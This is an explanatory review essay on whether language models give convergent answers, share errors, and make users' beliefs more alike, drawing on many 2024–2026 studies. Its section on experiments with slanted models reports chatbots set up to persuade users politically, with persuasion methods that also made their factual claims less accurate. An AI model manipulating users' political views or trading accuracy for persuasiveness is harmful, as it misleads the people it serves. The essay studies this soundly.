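Parikh's census avoids similarity scores by asking models for a single word and counting two answers as a match only if they are the same word. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The October version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with eight attempts per model.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of answers. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. When Parikh asked the models to pick any word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. For example, 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

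Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with a survey in which American students listed examples of each. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers but only 36 per cent of the students' first answers. For trees, 31 per cent of the students listed oak first. The comparison isn't exact because the students wrote lists and the models gave one word. Parikh also counted every model eight times and every student once, but the gap was just as wide when each model was counted once in the 14 categories with full data. A broader group of people would probably have given even more varied answers than these students, who were similar in age and nationality.

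These results are the best evidence that models agree more than people do when many answers are equally good. They provide little evidence about contested questions, on which models can differ considerably, as Grok's answers about gender show.

### Arguments about public questions

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested models on questions closer to politics. They took 61 forums from the magazine Boston Review and 195 debates from The New York Times, in which invited writers had answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Five models wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. A sixth model identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments were substantially the same. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 93 per cent of the time.

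In the newspaper debates, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. On the cleanliness question, all five models recommended basic hygiene but rejected an anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others wrote about advertising, religious ritual or differences between cultures. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'.

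The contrast probably exaggerates how much more varied people are in general. Newspaper editors have good reason to invite writers who will disagree, whereas the models received only the question. The researchers also chose one representative argument for each model, which may have excluded its more unusual ones. But the models' arguments were also less varied in the Boston Review forums, with 18.4 per cent unique, compared with 78.6 per cent of people's.

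The models did not all take the same side. On yes-or-no questions, 56.1 per cent of their essays supported the proposition, compared with 49.7 per cent of essays by people. The models also took strong positions less often than people did. Their essays were less varied mainly in the reasons they gave, so a test that recorded only whether each essay was for or against would have missed most of the loss of variety.

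Models can also favour the same approach to a problem. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best solution to climate change. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small base models. Post-trained models mentioned social and political change and alternative economic systems less often than base models did. The prompts asked for a "concrete" solution in one sentence, and post-trained models are better at following such instructions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a reader who asked several of these post-trained models would probably get an answer about technology from all of them. Every answer could be defensible, but the reader might never learn that some people see the problem as mainly political.

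### Factual claims compared with web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of the factual claims each model makes. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a model's claims in group *i*, the score is

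variety = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

This score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the model's actual claims. Suppose a model makes four different claims about Sandrel. If each makes up a quarter of the total, the score is 4. If one makes up 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, the score is about 1.8, because most of the model's answers repeat the same claim.

Every model scored lower for variety than the top 40 Google results on the same topics. The search results averaged 3,110, which was 18.7 per cent higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, which contradicts the idea that models are steadily narrowing. Retrieval also increased variety. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the same material.

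For five of the eight countries tested, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language, and the reverse was true for none. But the researchers asked their questions in English, and the research on Chinese state media showed that the language of a question affects which text a model draws on.

A false claim on a web page raises the score as much as a true one, so more variety is not necessarily better. The comparison is also between 40 pages by many authors and a single model. It shows what a user loses by asking one chatbot instead of reading widely, but not whether two chatbots would make the same claims.

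### Where the similarity comes from

One likely cause of similar answers is shared web text. Ceron and colleagues found almost the same political profile even in corpora that had been filtered differently. Another is shared synthetic text, because if two companies train on text from the same model, their own models may both pick up its patterns. Jiang and colleagues suggest both explanations but could not test them because the companies don't disclose enough about their training.

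Word frequency in ordinary text does not fully explain the models' choices. Parikh found that the models' favourite answer was the most common word among their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers when the models had to name a vegetable. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have averaged 12 per cent of answers instead of 63 per cent.

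Post-training can make models give the same answer more often without teaching them anything new. Suppose two base models, asked to name a tree, each say oak 50 per cent of the time, maple 30 per cent and pine 20 per cent. Their answers will match 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of the time. If post-training raises oak to 90 per cent in both and lowers maple to 6 per cent and pine to 4 per cent, their answers will match about 82 per cent of the time. If the models' most common answers had been different trees, the same shift towards each model's most common answer would have made them match less often.

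In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (August 2026) tried to establish how much each training stage contributes to the similarity of models' answers. They gave four open models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* after each step of post-training. The answers were already very similar after the first step, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Later training on preferences and rewards increased the similarity only modestly.

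The researchers fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples to test whether fine-tuning creates the similarity. The examples included 30 metaphors, but none covered the five test topics or used the comparisons the researchers expected. One comparison still became clearly the most common for each of four topics. The researchers then added one new metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the new metaphor used the comparison that was already most common, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of the answers. When it compared the topic to an unlikely food, such as time to a sandwich, the model never adopted the comparison. For time, the researchers had to add five to seven copies of the unlikely metaphor to change the answers.

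Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining but hardly introduces new ones. They also got base models, which have had no post-training, to repeat themselves by starting the text with "Sure! Happy to help." Llama then compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its metaphors, while two other base models mostly compared it to a thief. A base model can therefore have a strong favourite that others don't share, although all three agreed on their preferred comparisons for doubt and language.

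The study covers small models and five metaphor topics, and the researchers did not examine the pretraining text. Parikh's results largely support its findings. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the share of answers matching the other models' most common answers rose from 23 to 54 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, and only to 57 per cent after all later training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer at all. When Parikh compared probabilities instead, several base models already gave the most common answer the highest probability in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance.

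"Serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo base model never chose it in 199 valid answers, but it was the fine-tuned model's most common choice, at 14 per cent. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, an artificial random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. Synthetic data may have introduced this preference, although Parikh found only a correlation.

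Pretraining seems to supply many of the answers that different models favour, and early post-training seems to make models give them much more consistently. The evidence for this is stronger for metaphors and trees than for political arguments. For arguments, preferences learned from people might matter more. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, and all six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones. A developer who trained a model to score well with such evaluators could further narrow the range of its arguments.

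### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose *n* models each estimate a number, such as the death toll at Sandrel. Their errors average zero and have the same variance *v*, which measures how widely they scatter around the truth. The correlation between any two models' errors is *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*, because there are *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of size *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

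variance = *v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is *v*(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.68*v*. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.2*v*. The table gives the variance as a fraction of *v*.

| Models | Independent errors | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

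The variance never falls below *rv*, however many models a user consults. The formula can also understate the error, because it assumes that the models' errors average zero. If every model gives 31 because every schoolbook does, averaging their answers can't correct the figure.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public rankings. Among 71 models in one ranking, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models in the other, the figure was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company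 Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Mistakes in the answer key would also count as shared errors, and would matter more for accurate models, which make fewer mistakes. The 60 per cent figure is not a value for *r* in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

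Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between models. For 15 recent models, it averaged 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set, and it was slightly higher between models from the same family. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved them.

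Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss by how many independent judges the models are worth, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is *v* divided by the variance above. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

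Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of true-or-false questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both will be wrong on 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. When the two models agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one model alone and about 1 per cent for two models with independent errors. Choosing the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that models from different companies had less correlated errors than models from the same company, but accepted the same false claims almost as often.

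A second model may be more useful for finding what the first left out. When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked for varied arguments, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments people had made in the newspaper debates, while the five models together produced 73.9 per cent. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that different models tend to give different subsets of the correct answers. But even together, the models it tested named only 2 to 24 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's lists for various professions.

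## Whether reliance on chatbots makes people's beliefs more alike

Even if every chatbot gave the same account of Sandrel, people's beliefs would become more alike only if people asked chatbots about such things and received much the same answers. The answers would also have to change their minds, and nothing they read or heard elsewhere could change them back. Researchers have tested each of these steps separately, but they have hardly measured whether people's beliefs become more alike as a result.

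A chatbot can also change people's minds without making their views more alike. Suppose one group of voters rates a policy at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and another rates it at 80. If a chatbot moves both groups up by 5 points, they end at 25 and 85, as far apart as before. If it moves everyone a tenth of the way towards 60, they end at 24 and 78, narrowing the gap from 60 points to 54. The average change is larger in the first case, but only the second brings the groups' views closer together.

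### How many people ask chatbots about politics

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Around four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13 per cent got news from them.

Estimates of AI use for election information vary much more. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites a Pew estimate that 8 per cent of American adults have used AI for this purpose and an estimate of 40 per cent from two civic organisations. The study attributes the difference to how pollsters ask the question.

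Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend on the question asked and on whether the percentage is of voters or of chatbot users. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in Britain just after the general election of July 2024. Nine per cent included chatbots among their sources of political information. But 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of everyone surveyed, said they had used one for current affairs or political issues. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax change may not think of it as a source of political information.

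Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend on how often they must do so to be counted, too. In another survey by the Pew Research Center, 2 per cent of Americans said they often got news from chatbots, 7 per cent sometimes and 16 per cent rarely. The total is about 9 per cent without those who answered "rarely" and about 25 per cent with them. Questions about plans give different numbers. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15 per cent of registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots.

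These figures may leave out people who read an AI answer without meaning to consult a chatbot. Six in ten adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A voter who looks up a candidate and reads only the summary has relied on a language model, but might well tell a pollster they had not. The lower figures are therefore probably too low for judging whether beliefs converge.

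People also seldom use chatbots to debate politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5 per cent of users' messages in political conversations were for seeking information, writing or processing documents. Many of the conversations concerned public services, taxes or the courts. If chatbots influence these users, they probably do so more through the facts and framing in answers to practical requests than by winning arguments.

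### Whether users receive the same answers

Models from different companies often share arguments and mistakes, and far more Americans use ChatGPT than any other chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of adults used it, compared with about a quarter for Gemini and a tenth or fewer for Grok or Claude. Yet Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers about the midterm elections from seven AI products and found substantial differences in accuracy between products and significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

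A chatbot can also give different answers to two people who ask the same question, because it draws on their earlier conversations. The Princeton team tested this in the four days before the midterms of November 2026. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and put the same questions to each user's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, which were not told whether memory was on, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

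ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Asking twice in each setting let the researchers measure this variation and subtract it from the difference between the settings. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

If the answers given to Democrats moved 0.10 standard deviations to the left and those given to Republicans moved 0.10 to the right, the gap between them would grow by 0.20 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of a point. Individual answers can change much more than this average. With memory off, one Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation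 in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

The Princeton results are preliminary, and both judges were language models. The team measured ChatGPT's answers, not what users believed after reading them. Still, the audit is better evidence about everyday use than tests in fresh accounts, and it suggests that ChatGPT tells Democrats and Republicans mostly the same things when they ask the same question.

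### Experiments with models told to take a side

The best-known experiments on whether AI changes minds used models that researchers had deliberately slanted. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) slanted a writing assistant that suggested how to continue a text. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) report that some early experiments on such suggestions found an influence and others did not.

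Fisher and colleagues randomly gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants discussed two obscure political topics with the model, including ones like covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They then divided a city's remaining budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their figures after talking to the model.

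On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a given shift to the right, compared with Democrats who used the neutral model. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model raised these odds about fourfold in both parties. The liberal model had no extra effect on those topics, because the neutral model had already moved both parties to the left without being instructed to. But one of the topics was the Lacey Act, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife, and people may have just liked the law once they knew what it was.

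The budget results come closer to showing convergence. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These were the largest changes in each party, so people moved most when the model disagreed with them. If everyone used the same slanted model, this pattern would bring the parties closer together. The pattern may be partly a ceiling effect, since people who already agree with a model have little room to move.

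Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. PsyPost's *A few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* notes, however, that the experiment measured only immediate effects.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of persuasion, including whether it lasted. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the researchers used 19 models to try to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

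Conversations with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect remained. At that rate, a 10-point effect would shrink to about 4 points after a month. If one adult in ten had such a conversation, the population's average opinion would then differ by about 0.4 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, though people who hear arguments from both sides might well be moved less.

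The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which added 2.29 points to the effect of simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the models personal information about the user added only 0.43 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This finding matters for ordinary chatbots because they also make many factual claims, though they do not usually choose them to win an argument.

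*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a similar experiment on the 2024 presidential election with more than 2,000 people. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The models in all these experiments were set up to take a side, so the results don't show how far an ordinary chatbot with a mild, unintended lean moves people who ask it for information.

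### What happens when people just look things up

In a test much closer to ordinary use, Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research political issues with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Before and after doing the research, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects.

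Researching a subject widened the gap between people's belief in true and false statements by about 0.26 points, compared with subjects they had not researched. This effect differed by only 0.02 points between chatbot and search users. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes for both subjects, while search users took about 20.

The researchers' conclusion that the two methods were equally effective is slightly stronger than their data support. They had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 points of zero as negligible, but their estimate has a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50 per cent more effective. The experiment does make it unlikely that these chatbots left people much worse informed.

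In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey reported a similar result from two nationally representative experiments on American crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet resources, but about as much as those who used Google.

Luettgau and colleagues also measured political opinions. After researching a subject, people agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The gap in agreement widened by about 0.23 points, and the change was nearly the same with chatbots as with search. A shift to the left after using a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot's own slant caused it. Some progressive statements on these subjects may fit the facts better, or the websites people found may lean the same way as the text that models learn from.

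This comparison covers only average changes, so it doesn't show whether people's beliefs became more alike. Chatbot users could learn as much as search users and shift equally far to the left, yet end up with less varied reasons because they had read more similar text. Researchers could test this by comparing how much people's beliefs, and their arguments for them, vary after each kind of research.

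In separate trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support users' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive models with no persuasive conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues compared them with a chatbot that was already informing people, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict, though they seem to. Arguing for random sides may also have pushed people in opposite directions, so that the effects cancelled out in the averages.

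### Whether other sources correct the effect

For now, most people get their news from several places. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent of British voters had used television for political information and 27 per cent newspapers. For breaking news, only 1 per cent of Americans turn first to a chatbot and 36 per cent to a news organisation they prefer, according to a Pew poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*. A voter who gets a slanted answer about a tax from a chatbot is therefore quite likely to hear the other side on television.

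This protection is much weaker for subjects that the news doesn't cover. People are unlikely to come across a second account of Sandrel by accident. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, a result in the theory of learning. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but it need not make a population better off on average, because copiers also pass on outdated knowledge. In the simulations, the paradox persisted when people could copy from an AI system that tracked the population's average, but disappeared when people relearned for themselves after a copied answer failed.

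That remedy works only if people notice the failure. Someone who bakes at the wrong temperature on a chatbot's advice gets a burnt cake and looks for a better recipe. A student who writes that 31 people died at Sandrel will probably get full marks, since the teacher's book gives the same number. Answers about history, and framings in general, seldom fail in a way the reader could notice.

Other sources may also repeat what a model wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies what happens when chatbots retrieve their own writing, and describes a related danger from human writers. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time might write an article about the films it lists. A chatbot that later searches the web would find that article and treat it as support for the list. Software that detects machine-written text would not flag the article, because a person wrote it. As *RAG Collapse*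 acknowledges, writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

If people rely on the same narrow answers and then write down what they have learned, the narrowing could reinforce itself. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, calls this knowledge collapse, which he defines as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is available and worth having. If nobody thinks an archive is worth visiting, its contents go unused even while it stays open.

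He simulates this with a deliberately simple model. Everything there is to know forms a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the rather wide tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something and how. They can pay full price for a random draw from the whole distribution, as a historian does in an archive, or pay less for an AI answer, which is a random draw from the middle only. In the standard version, every AI answer falls within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.

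Every draw becomes public. The simulation estimates what the public knows from the latest 100 draws and compares it with the truth using the Hellinger distance:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = (1/√2) × √( ∫ (√*p*(*x*) − √*q*(*x*))² d*x* )

Here *p* is public knowledge and *q* is the truth. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. People earn more the closer their draw brings public knowledge to the truth. A draw that reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 is worth 0.1 times a number that varies by person and represents ability or optimism.

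People have a reason to resist the narrowing. When everyone relies on AI, the tails are neglected, so a draw from them is worth more and someone may pay for it. But people can't know a draw's value in advance. They estimate it from past rounds and revise the estimate only gradually. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over and mistakes what the public currently knows for everything there is to know.

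After nine generations, public beliefs were 0.09 from the truth when AI answers cost as much as full research, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson's main result is that the 20 per cent discount left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. He gives 3.2 times for the larger discount, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

The result depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. Peterson's AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which in a normal distribution is about 45 per cent of what there is to know. When he moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, which would omit about 5 per cent, the effect was minimal. Current chatbots offer less variety than web search, but the best of them came fairly close by Wright and colleagues' measure, and users can also ask for unusual views. However, a real chatbot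 may repeat a common error, while Peterson's AI is perfectly accurate within its range.

Generational turnover matters just as much. Without it, the simulated public lost some knowledge in the tails, but the loss did not grow into a collapse. The damage was also smaller when people learned the value of rare knowledge faster. Peterson says that the distribution is a metaphor, so "2.3 times" describes the simulation and is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing what would have to go wrong. In it, easily obtained answers do lasting harm when people don't notice what is missing and their successors never learn that it existed.

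*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another way the same outcome can arise. In this model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. AI advice replaces that effort, so individuals get good recommendations but the community's knowledge shrinks. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can do more good than harm, but very accurate AI is harmful on balance. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, people lose the incentive to learn, and that knowledge keeps declining.

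*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of such a model, agrees that the danger is real but argues that the result depends on how much less effort people make when they have AI, which nobody has measured. It also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. If AI does add to the common stock of knowledge, that stock could grow even if people learn less.

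### When models learn from earlier models

Collapse can also happen inside the models, because text they write ends up in later training data. Peterson describes a demonstration by Shumailov and colleagues in which each model was trained on the output of the one before. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about architecture, while the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

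Rare information disappears before the text turns to nonsense, partly by chance. Suppose one in a hundred texts about Sandrel gives the union's figure of 140, and an older model has the same chance of including it in each text it writes. If a new model learns only from a hundred of the older model's texts, the chance that none of them includes the figure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, no later model in the chain can recover the figure. Real developers also train on text written by people, and Peterson cites research in which adding such text preserved the original variety under some conditions.

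In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West tested whether having several models slows the decline. They began with copies of one small model and divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training, each model wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among the models for the next round. They did this ten times and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not seen.

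At first a single model did best because it was trained on all the data. Its performance soon declined, and the group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The 16 models began badly because each was trained on very little text, but they improved over time. Using several models still helped when the researchers mixed 10 per cent original text into every round, and it helped more when the models were somewhat larger.

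This supports the idea that models with different training can correct one another's errors. But the largest model had only 350 million parameters, and the score measures how well models predict an encyclopedia, not how many viewpoints survive. The researchers also gave each model a different part of the data from the start. Companies that all train on much the same web text may benefit less, however many models they release.

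### Convergence in ideas and writing

Researchers have measured convergence directly in creative work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared how varied people's work was with and without AI, and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the loss as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity followed a normal distribution, about 63 per cent of work done with AI would be more alike than the average for work done without it, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

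The effect was stronger when the task limited what people could write about. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that selective publication explained it. They told PsyPost, in *Generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that the effect also appeared in real-world data. Their analysis suggests that it may persist after people stop using AI.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), an earlier meta-analysis, found a much larger loss in the diversity of ideas (0.86 standard deviations). The loss may also depend on people's goals. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which rewarding writers for originality made their AI-assisted texts less alike.

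These studies concern stories, ideas and other creative output. Someone who accepts a chatbot's plot for a story hasn't adopted a belief, and two people can write in the same style while holding different beliefs. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports a broader claim by researchers at the University of Southern California that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. They made the claim in an opinion paper, which interprets such evidence but doesn't measure beliefs. The creative studies do make convergence of beliefs more plausible, especially in framing, because a writer who uses a model's outline for an essay on Sandrel probably also accepts what the outline presents as the main issue.

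### Uniformity or division

Critics of social media usually feared division, because people could surround themselves with others who agreed with them. Chatbots could have either effect. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) model the choice mathematically for writing style. Each writer has a preferred style *r* and is drawn towards the style *q* of a shared AI model by an amount λ between 0 and 1. In the long run, the writer's style becomes

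(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

If each writer moves a fraction λ of the way toward the model's style, the difference between any two writers shrinks to 1 − λ times what it was. If λ is 0.3, they keep 70 per cent of their original difference. If the model also learns from what people write and λ is the same for everyone, the common style changes, but people end up no closer together than they would with a model that doesn't learn. A personalised model, which learns mainly from one user, can preserve the differences between users.

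If beliefs behaved in the same way, which nobody has shown, the effect would depend largely on how much chatbots tailor their answers to each user. At present, ChatGPT's memory seems to shift its political answers only slightly, so users get mostly the same answers. The amount of tailoring may also differ by subject. ChatGPT can often infer from earlier conversations whether a user is a Republican, and it can adjust what it emphasises about a Senate race. Those conversations don't indicate which account of a 1911 dock strike the user would prefer, so everyone is likely to get the same one. Chatbots could therefore make people's beliefs more alike on subjects they have never thought about and slightly less alike on subjects where they already have a side.

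If conservatives all used one chatbot and liberals another, opinions might become more alike within each group while the groups moved apart. There is little sign of this yet, since far more people use ChatGPT than Grok.

Fears of uniformity are much older than AI. Peterson mentions the twelfth-century Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te, who complained that the spread of books had led people to stop memorising and comparing texts, so that errors were repeated. After the Second World War, critics worried that a few television channels would make everyone think alike. Yet American radio became more varied in the 1950s and 1960s, with local stations for ethnic minorities and unusual musical tastes. Then scandals over bribes to disc jockeys led to rules that moved the choice of records to central music directors. The variety of programmes depended on who chose them as well as on the number of outlets.

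Peter and colleagues compare chatbots with mass media in their power to set the agenda, meaning their influence over which subjects people think about. Newspapers and broadcasters had this power, and the internet spread it among search engines, recommendation systems and ordinary users. It could return to a few companies if a few language models become the main way to find things out. That has not happened yet, since far more people still turn to television or a news site than to a chatbot for news. But a chatbot will answer questions about any subject, including the majority that television never had time to cover.

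Viewers of a television bulletin all saw the same report, so rivals and critics could object to it in public. A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, and nobody else knows what it left out. To find out what answers voters were getting from ChatGPT before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had to ask 160 of them for access to their accounts.
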